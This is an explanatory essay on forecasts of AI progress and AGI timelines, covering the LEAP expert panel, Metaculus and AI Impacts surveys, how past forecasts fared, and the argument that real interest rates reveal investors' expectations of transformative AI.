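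The institute compared its four groups of experts in pairs, on every question where one answer clearly meant faster AI progress than another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. So the panel's economists and computer scientists expect much the same future. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. The two results could both hold, because most of LEAP's industry group work elsewhere, so the views of those companies' staff would hardly affect the group's median. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39%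 of American adults.

Individual experts disagree much more than the groups do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The range from 2039 to 2065 covers only the typical expert's own uncertainty. If the AGI question follows the same pattern, that range is too narrow to summarize expert opinion, and including the disagreement would double the variance and widen the range by a factor of √2, from 26 years to about 37.

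The panel decides by vote whether AGI exists, so the panelists also had to predict that vote. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and thinks her colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2050. In 2025 the institute planned to run the panel for three years, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical for now.

Panelists rate AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. These two levels correspond roughly to transformative AI, so the experts' mean forecast for it by 2040 is 35%, up from 32% in 2025. The panel's median AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median. The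 milestones also differ, since AI could change the world as much as agriculture did without yet outperforming strong professionals in every office job.

### What the panel's 23% means

In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The average expert supposedly gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but not transformative.

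The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The panelists had therefore not given either probability. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mismatch, and titotal, a blogger on the forum, raised it with the institute and published an analysis.

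A predicted share of a vote is not a probability. A candidate who is predicted to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. Panelists who predict that 30% of their colleagues will choose "slow" all write 30%, whether they are certain of that figure or only think it is the most likely one.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to choose it if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the vote, v, is

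v = p × a + (1 − p) × b

so her probability is

p = (v − b) / (a − b)

Two panelists who both answer 23% can therefore hold very different beliefs.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

A panelist would have the same number for both only if she trusted her colleagues to judge unanimously and correctly. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule, as titotal pointed out. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average expectation in the formula. If it had used absolute error, a panelist with a probability of 23% and the shares in the table's second row should have answered 10%, the more likely of the two results, instead of 28%.

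Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted giving a probability. The published average probably mixes predicted votes with probabilities.

The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less still had to divide the vote among the three scenarios, so the 28% includes any support for much slower progress. One critic gave even the slow scenario less than one chance in a thousand of coming true by the end of 2030. Connacher Murphy, who works on the panel, replied that some panelists thought it had already come true.

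The institute asked about a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, and a vote gives it something to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, another member of the team, added that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what others will say. titotal replied that readers can't use a single number to separate a panelist's view of AI from her view of her colleagues, and suggested asking for both.

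The institute corrected its announcement on 25 November 2025. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. That forecast can be checked in 2030 if the institute holds the vote. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other findings. But this question was the closest the survey came to asking whether AI would transform the world within five years.

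Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains of another gap between a LEAP report and the blog post summarizing it, this time on when AI would beat superforecasters at ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. By July, several AI systems had matched superforecasters on the test, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

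### Metaculus

Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI. The "weakly general" kind, as The Decoder describes it, is a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and explain how it works. The stronger kind, according to Longterm Wiki, must pass a Turing test, have robotic abilities, and score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

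Metaculus's general AI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in one respect, because it requires robotics and LEAP ignores physical work. Yet the Metaculus median is about 20 years earlier. This may be partly because a system could pass all the Metaculus tests without being able to replace a good accountant. The two groups of forecasters also differ. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put 1.7% on dates after 2199, whereas LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100.

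Metaculus's median dates have moved both later and earlier. The median for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025. A year later, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, it was April 2033, and by late July 2026 it had moved earlier again, to November 2030. Between June and late July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027. The number of forecasters rose from about 1,700 to 1,800 in the same weeks, so newcomers may have caused part of the change.

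An earlier swing was far larger. When The Decoder reported on the weakly general question, the median was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. The question was still open in July 2026. A single missed median proves little, because half of all such dates should turn out too early, but this miss came after forecasters had moved the date by more than 16 years in about one year.

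### AI researchers and the wording of the question

AI Impacts has asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both are about feasibility, not adoption by employers, and respondents must assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime.

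*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The second date should be no later than the first, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts remarked that the two questions had, "as always", received "very different answers".

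The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is much larger than the 13-year change in the date for tasks since the 2022 survey. Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about the newer survey, shows that the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Comparing the old date for tasks, 2060, with the new date for occupations, 2116, would wrongly suggest that researchers now expected AI much later, when their answers to both questions had moved earlier.

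Nobody knows which question better measures the researchers' beliefs. People asked about "every occupation" may think of surgeons and judges, while people asked about "every task" may think of small pieces of work that a machine could plausibly do. LEAP's AGI question mentions every non-physical occupation, so the same effect may have pushed its median later.

The 2047 date is the year in which the average of the researchers' forecasts reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it a median. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and half gave the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of the 1,714 sets of answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski, who used the median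 and gave the two questions equal weight, would report a 20% chance that automation of all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the researchers put the chance by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

Another concern in the review is that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce this bias and checked which groups were more likely to respond, but the views of people who did not respond remain unknown.

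Expert medians have changed surprisingly little over a longer period. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a much older survey, in which respondents could choose any year from 2012 onwards. The median year they gave for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. After more than a decade of great improvement in AI, LEAP's experts gave a median of 2050, although the two surveys used different milestones and samples.

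### How the forecasts have done

The researchers also gave dates for narrower achievements, and AI seems to have reached one of them decades early. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 researchers in a December 2024 survey gave a median of about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

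Many people who had thought more about the question also doubted it would happen soon. In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, and the most doubtful quarter gave 30% or less. Todd, a writer on AI who had been more optimistic than most of the panel, put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened.

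| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | Most LEAP forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by May 2026 |
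| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were well above the panel's average, so the typical panelist missed by more than Todd did. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. The forecasters were right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

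An earlier scoring by the institute showed the same order. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and experts how well AI would do on four tests, covering programming, graduate-level science, reasoning about images and using software tools. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, the superforecasters gave the results AI achieved by 2025 an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

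How damaging this is depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would make the combination less likely than one in 11,000, because 0.097⁴ is about 0.00009. But the same advances raised all four scores. If the results were bound to come together, they amount to one surprise with a probability of about one in ten, which good forecasters often experience.

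Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts of five benchmarks for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The medians for two more benchmarks were also close, but the median was 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. These forecasts were made about a year ahead, while the larger misses elsewhere mostly involved longer periods, or 2026, when progress sped up.

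The boldest forecasters have been too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate to about 75%. But revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

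AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges company leaders' predictions more harshly than Todd does. Of the five famous predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one came true on time. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd's rule allows predictions to be up to a year late. The stricter test is better for someone using leaders' statements to plan for a particular year.

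### What the misses imply for 2050

The simplest response to these misses is to move long-range dates earlier. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert forecast AGI in 24 years. If AI progresses twice as fast as that expert assumed and nothing else delays it, the 24 years become 12 and AGI would arrive in 2038. If half of the 24 years is for obstacles that benchmarks don't measure, only the other 12 are halved, and AGI would arrive in 2044.

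So the size of the correction depends on what the experts think is still missing. Because LEAP's AGI has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation, it arrives only when AI can do the hardest one. AI that can prove theorems may still be bad at running a school or managing a long legal case, and years could pass between the first occupation it masters and the last. The forecasters correctly predicted small effects on employment, which supports this view. But their success also supports the idea that companies adopt AI slowly, which wouldn't delay AGI as LEAP defines it.

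Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late predicted 2025 benchmark scores about equally well. If the two groups made similar predictions, the results cannot show which group is right about AGI. Their disagreement would then be about what happens after the benchmarks are solved, and nobody has scored those forecasts yet.

Short-range forecasts and long-range dates are also only loosely connected in LEAP's answers. Superforecasters expected less AI progress than experts did on most of the 2025 questions where the two groups differed, and Todd found that the superforecasters' forecasts were further off. Yet in 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They had also raised their estimate of AI's impact twice as much as the experts had since 2025, perhaps because they had been more surprised.

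The misses matter more for forecasts about quantities that were already growing fast. The median expert forecast that AI would handle 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, up from about 1.5 hours when the survey opened, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027. But when the institute asked when AI would reach eight hours, the median expert answered 2030, which implies that each doubling would take more than two years from 2027 onwards. The two medians may come from different people, and progress could slow if companies run short of chips or money. But it is more likely that many panelists extended the recent trend for a few months and then fell back on a general feeling that such things take years.

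Todd admits to something similar. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. If LEAP's experts did the same for AGI, their date of 2050 is too late, though the benchmark record can't show by how much. The eight-hour forecast is a more useful test of their habits than the AGI forecast, because the superforecasters' median for it was 2028 and the public's was 2037, and METR's measurements will show many years before 2050 who was closest.

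## From real interest rates to AI timelines

Anyone who lends money for thirty years has to decide what a dollar in the 2050s is worth to them now. In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that lenders who thought transformative AI was likely to arrive within the life of a bond would demand a much higher real interest rate than they were accepting at the time. The three turned the post into a paper later that year, and its 2026 version is titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

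### The Ramsey rule

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate over some period and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later even if they will be no richer later. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another in return for interest. Someone with a low σ wants to spend about the same every year. If she expects to be richer next year, only a high interest rate will persuade her to save today. In the standard model, 1/σ is the same number as γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, so a person with log utility has a σ of 1. (The forum post writes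 the rule as r = ρ + σg because it uses σ for the inverse.)

With log utility and a time preference rate (ρ) of 1%, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 2% when consumption grows 1% a year, which is close to what rich countries were paying. When consumption grows 30% a year, it gives 31%. Real yields in Chow and colleagues' data never exceeded 5%. Economists usually put the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (σ) between 0.2 and 2, and even at 2 the rule gives 16% for 30% growth.

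The rule applies to the long run. Over a year or two the relationship can reverse, because a central bank that raises interest rates slows the economy, so the argument uses bonds that last ten years or more. Comparing bonds of different lengths also gives information about timing, since a long-term rate is roughly the average of the yearly rates it covers. If everyone were certain that growth would jump from 1% to 30% in twenty years, the ten-year rate would stay at 2% and the thirty-year rate would be about 11%.

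### Uncertain growth and the chance of extinction

Nobody is certain when advanced AI will arrive, so the argument needs a version of the rule that allows for several possible futures. Economists call this version the Euler equation and derive it from the condition that a lender is content with the amount she is lending.

If she lends one more dollar, she gives up something worth u′(C₀), the value to her of an extra dollar at her current consumption, C₀. A year later she gets back 1 + r dollars. Each is then worth u′(C₁), which is lower the more she is consuming by that time. She discounts this by a factor β because she is impatient, and by δ, the probability that she will be alive. She is content when the cost equals the benefit, which gives

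1 = (1 + r) × βδ × E[u′(C₁)/u′(C₀)]

where E is the average over the futures in which she survives.

The stochastic discount factor is the value today of one extra dollar in each possible future. It is β × u′(C₁)/u′(C₀) if the lender is alive in that future and zero if she is dead. With log utility, u′(C) is 1/C, so the calculation requires only her impatience, β, and the growth of her consumption.

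| What happens over the coming year | Value today of a dollar paid at the end of it |
|---|---|
| Consumption grows by 1% | 98.0¢ |
| Consumption grows by 30% | 76.2¢ |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 0¢ |

A bond that pays a dollar in a year is worth the average of that dollar's present value in each possible future, weighted by the probability of each future. If growth of 1% is certain, the bond costs 98.0 cents and the real rate is 2.0%. With a 10% chance of 30% growth, and 1% growth otherwise, it costs 95.8 cents and the rate is 4.3%. With a 10% chance of extinction instead, it costs 88.2 cents and the rate is about 13%.

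Average growth in the second case is 3.9%, which would give an interest rate of 4.9% under the Ramsey rule. The true rate is lower because lenders would have little need for the money in a boom, so they give that outcome less weight. They price the bond as a risk-neutral investor would if she thought the boom had a 7.9% chance. The interest rate, like the price of a contract on AGI, therefore reflects beliefs weighted by how much investors value money in each outcome.

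The same real rate can also reflect many combinations of beliefs. Lenders would demand a real rate of 4.3% if they saw a 10% chance of the boom and no chance of extinction, a 5% chance of the boom and a 1.1% chance of extinction, or no chance of the boom and a 2.2% chance of extinction. Each percentage point of extinction risk affects the rate as much as about 4.5 percentage points of boom probability.

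Fear of becoming poorer pushes interest rates down. Suppose lenders see a 10% chance of the boom and an 8.5% chance that their consumption will fall by a fifth, perhaps because AI takes their jobs. A dollar in the bad future is worth $1.24 to them today, so they want to save more for it, which brings the rate back to 2.0%. Some economists have built models in which such fears cause interest rates to fall when people expect AI, including the model in the paper whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution.

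### Growth forecasts and interest rates

Some economists had disputed that growth and real rates move together in practice. Chow and colleagues blamed poor measurement of real rates. Researchers usually estimate them by taking the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracting a guess at expected inflation based on past inflation. In September 2023, this method would have put expected US inflation for the coming year at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

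Chow and colleagues used two other measures. One was the yield on inflation-linked bonds, for 14 countries. The other was the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds minus professional forecasts of inflation, from surveys covering 89 countries. They subtracted an estimate of the risk that each government would default, then compared the results with forecasts of growth over the next ten years.

Their preferred test was whether real rates rose when forecasters became more optimistic about growth. They ran it 12 ways, using changes between consecutive surveys, over two years and over five years. All 12 coefficients were positive, ranging from 0.2 to 1, and 11 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The average was 0.53, so a rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate.

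If that coefficient holds at any growth rate, growth of 30% would bring a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%, which would still be unmistakable. But no country in the data had expected growth anywhere near 30%. Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, though they report similar results with those cases included. A change in expected growth from 2% to 30% would be 56 times that half-point limit.

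Growth forecasts also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in interest rates across the 12 tests (an R² of 0.01 to 0.10). At least nine tenths of the variation therefore came from other causes or measurement error. Other causes have rarely moved real rates by more than a few percentage points, so a change of 15 or 30 points would still stand out, but a change of one point is hard to interpret.

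The paper also compares real yields in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with how fast each economy grew over the next 10 to 20 years. Higher yields were followed by faster growth. On a line fitted to these data, the US ten-year yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year, and the October 2026 yield of 2.78% corresponds to nearly 4%. Chow and colleagues warned that this reading takes the line "far too seriously", partly because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together. A test using patent announcements, meant to show that expected growth causes high rates, was still unfinished in the 2023 paper.

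Almost all the evidence on how expecting extinction would affect saving is indirect, and comes from studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills people at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies may understate the effect of expected extinction, because a dying person can still save for her children. Nobody has observed whether investors who fear that everyone will die save less.

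### Putting arrival dates into the model

In the forum post, Chow and colleagues also reasoned from timelines to interest rates. They took their arrival dates from a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares trends in computing power with estimates of how much computing the human brain does. They gave transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. They assumed that the economy would grow by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrived, and that its arrival would bring a 15% chance of extinction and otherwise raise growth to 30% a year.

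With these assumptions the thirty-year real rate was 5.9%. Without any chance of transformative AI it was 2.8%.

Most of the difference comes from the 37% chance, on the yearly probabilities above, that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2052. If it has arrived, a dollar from a thirty-year bond is usually worth very little, because ten years of 30% growth make people about 14 times as rich. So the bond's price depends mainly on the chance that AI takes longer than thirty years, and hardly at all on what AI does once it arrives. Chow and colleagues found that raising the probability of extinction from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

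Changing the dates had a much larger effect.

| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from the start of 2023 | Rise in the thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual thirty-year rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, lower than the model's rate with no AI. Chow and colleagues regard this as a known fault of such simple models, which omit things like saving for emergencies, so they rely on how much AI raises the model's rate rather than on the rate's level. But applying that rise to actual rates requires a baseline, and nobody observes what the interest rate would have been if lenders had given AI no thought.

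This weakens the argument more for long timelines than for short ones. If lenders in 2022 had believed there was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032, the real rate without AI would have had to be about −5% to produce the actual rate of 1.6%, and nothing else in the economy suggested a rate that low. If they had believed there was a 20% chance by 2043, the rate without AI would have had to be 0.5%, which is quite possible when populations are ageing and saving heavily. The 2022 evidence is therefore strong against a market that expected transformative AI within ten years but weak against one that expected it in thirty.

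### Long timelines or a mistaken market

Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for decades, and bond prices reflected this, or the market was wrong and investors could make a lot of money.

They thought the first was the better starting point because of the efficient-market hypothesis, which in its loose form means that nobody can expect to beat the market regularly by trading on public information. A price can still be wrong, but an ordinary trader can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

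Chow and colleagues give an example from 1954, when the US announced tests of the hydrogen bomb without disclosing what was in it. The economist Armen Alchian noticed that the share price of lithium producers had risen by 461% while those of radioactive metal producers had barely moved, and lithium was indeed the ingredient. The example shows that market prices can reveal a secret, but some people already knew this one, and it affected a few companies' sales almost at once. No one has inside knowledge of what the economy will be like in 2050. Chow and colleagues list testing how well markets forecast over long periods as future work.

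### Whether a believer could profit

The efficient-market argument depends on people who would make money by correcting a mistaken price. Someone who believes in short timelines can try to do so in two ways.

The first is to short long-term government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at what she hopes is a lower price. At a real rate of 1.6%, a bond that pays an inflation-adjusted dollar in thirty years costs 62 cents. If other investors came to share Cotra's timeline and the rate rose by three percentage points, the bond would cost 26 cents. Chow and colleagues estimated that such a rise would take at least $1 trillion off the value of US Treasury bonds, and they used that figure to measure how much money investors would be ignoring if the market was wrong.

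The trade is risky even for someone who is right about AI. If the real rate fell by one percentage point before it rose, the bond would cost 84 cents and she would have lost a third of what she sold it for. Her broker could then ask for more money than she has and close the position. She also needs other investors to change their minds well before AI arrives. If they do so only once growth is already taking off, she profits when she has least use for the money, and if AI kills everyone overnight, she never profits.

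Chow and colleagues replied that the last case is narrow, because it requires both that AI take over with almost no warning and that investors not see the danger until the end. They wrote that anyone who refuses the bet for this reason should check that she really believes both.

The second way is to borrow, which works even if the market never corrects itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will go extinct next year, and the real interest rate is zero. If they borrow $10, they expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive to them at any rate below 100%. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists with short timelines borrow this way to pay for AI safety work.

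However, few people can borrow much at the rate the US Treasury pays, and lenders want collateral or a steady income. Many people with short timelines could be spending more and saving less, as the theory recommends, without moving the interest rate much, because each person's savings are a tiny part of a worldwide market. Pushing the rate up would take people with short timelines who hold a sizeable share of the world's wealth, or funds willing to bet other people's money for years.

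### Whose beliefs the rate reflects

In *Basil Halperin*, an interview with the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, Halperin first said that a market price reflects the belief of the marginal trader, whose next purchase or sale sets the price, and that one would expect this trader to be the best informed. When pressed, he said the most reliable prediction from theory is that the price reflects an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps by willingness to take risks. He added that economists had done surprisingly little work on how assets are priced when investors disagree.

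If well-informed traders set the real interest rate, it is a forecast and deserves some deference. If it instead reflects an average of investors' beliefs weighted by wealth, a small group with good reasons to expect transformative AI would barely affect it. In the one-year example with log utility, the real rate would be about 15% if everyone saw a 50% chance of the boom. If the people who saw that chance held a tenth of the wealth and everyone else saw none, the rate would be 3.2%. If they held a hundredth, it would be 2.1%.

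Chow and colleagues used the same weighting to answer another objection, that only a few people might gain from AI while everyone else kept saving. They replied that those few would own much of the wealth, so their wish to spend more now would still drive the real interest rate. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

Fradkin doubted that rates would give any early warning. He couldn't imagine investors with enough money to move rates expecting 30% growth before other statistics made it obvious, for example by showing data centres and power plants absorbing 5% or 10% of the economy. Halperin answered that interest rates respond to expected growth, whereas wages would fall only after the technology existed. But he agreed that the answer depends on how efficient one thinks markets are.

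### What has happened to yields since 2022

The yield on thirty-year inflation-linked bonds has risen from 1.6% to about 3% since the forum post appeared, so anyone who shorted them then has made money. Over that time, such a bond that makes a single payment at maturity would have lost about a quarter of its value after inflation. The ten-year yield was 2.78% in October 2026. According to the asset manager State Street, it was about −1.1% in mid-2021.

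If expectations of transformative AI caused the whole rise in the thirty-year yield since 2022, the forum post's model implies roughly a 25% chance that it arrives within twenty years. If they caused a fifth of the rise, the chance would be about 6%. ING's strategists attributed a fifth of this year's rise to AI of any kind. The ten-year and thirty-year yields are also close together, whereas investors who expected a sudden change in the 2040s would demand a much higher yield on the thirty-year bond.

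Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", estimate that the US "natural" real interest rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They find that news about AI does not explain the increase and that news about government budgets and the central bank does not explain most of it, so they describe the rise as a puzzle.

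Yields on inflation-linked bonds are an imperfect measure of real interest rates. They include compensation for the risk of lending for a long time, and a little more because these bonds are harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries. The Treasury also promises to repay at least the original sum even if prices have fallen. An investor who expects AI to make most things cheaper would value that promise and accept a lower yield.

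It is harder to believe now than in January 2023 that bond investors have never thought about transformative AI. Christensen and Rudebusch note that the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, discussed transformative AI and the natural rate in its June 2026 annual report. They also quote Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who had modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. The bond manager PIMCO expects AI to lower neutral rates for some years, even if growth rises, because people will want safe savings. A 2026 Reuters column argues instead that an AI productivity boom is already raising them.

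Investors and officials debate whether AI will modestly raise or lower interest rates, but they mostly discuss it as a source of faster productivity growth. There is much less sign of investors putting a probability on growth of 30% or on extinction. If they haven't considered those outcomes, a low interest rate is weak evidence about how likely they are. Chow and colleagues point out that ordinary savers don't have to consider them, as long as the people who trade in financial markets do.

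Halperin now makes a narrower claim for the argument. In a March 2026 interview with the Mercatus Center, when the thirty-year real yield was 2.75%, he called the argument a "simple gut check" and thought it ruled out growth of 10% or more in the near future. Growth of 5%, which is faster than US growth in the late 1990s, would be hard to detect in interest rates. He attributed most of the rise in yields since the pandemic to monetary policy and efforts to reduce inflation, though he thought borrowing by AI companies was probably also contributing.

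He doesn't take his own timeline from the bond market either. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he saw a 10% to 15% chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030, and a 50% to 80% chance of it happening between 2035 and 2050. If he meant growth of 30% or extinction, those beliefs would imply a thirty-year real rate of between 7% and 8% under the forum post's model. The actual rate at the time was 2.6%. He said his view depended more on other evidence, such as the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and that he used interest rates mainly as a check on the very shortest timelines. Asked whether he was saving less because of AI, he said he paid only enough into his retirement account to get the matching funds.

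## Models in which expected AI lowers interest rates or leaves them unchanged

Halperin's rough check works only if lenders demand higher interest rates when they expect advanced AI. Economists have described several reasons why such lenders might accept the usual rate or a lower one. If any of these reasons is strong enough, investors could expect AI to transform the economy soon even though the real yield is just under 3%.

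### Uncertainty about growth

The Ramsey rule assumes that lenders know how fast their consumption will grow. Lenders who don't know have a reason to save as a precaution, because money is worth most to them in the futures where they turn out poor. If growth follows a bell curve (measured in logarithms) with variance Var, the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Ordinary fluctuations in growth barely affect the interest rate. With σ at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the variance is 0.0004 and the last term lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. A standard deviation of 10 points would lower it by 2 points, as much as a one-point fall in expected growth would.

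AI is more likely to make people unsure about growth over decades than over one year, and that uncertainty compounds. The table gives the thirty-year real rate for lenders with log utility and a time preference of 1%.

| Growth that lenders expect over thirty years | Average growth | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year for certain | 2% | 3.0% |
| 0% or 4% a year, equally likely | 2% | 2.4% |
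| 0% or 5% a year, equally likely | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 2% or 5% a year, equally likely | 3.5% | 4.2% |

In the third row, lenders expect faster growth on average than in the first, but they accept a lower rate because one possible outcome is thirty years without growth. In the last row, AI either speeds up growth or changes nothing. This uncertainty keeps the rate a little below the 4.5% that lenders would demand if they were sure of 3.5% growth, but the rate is still more than a percentage point higher than it would be without AI.

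In this model, a chance of faster growth always raises the rate if the alternative is no change. Uncertainty about AI lowers the rate only if lenders think AI might leave them poorer than they would have been without it. There is also some evidence against this channel. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around the release of new AI models and concluded that changes in uncertainty about growth did not appear to explain the movements.

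### New goods and other people's spending

Growth lowers the value of an extra dollar because people run out of things they badly want, but they may not run out if AI keeps inventing new things to want. In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker gives the example of television, which has become cheaper and much better. If goods improve while their prices stay the same, Decker argues, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now, so people who expect AGI might save more and push rates down.

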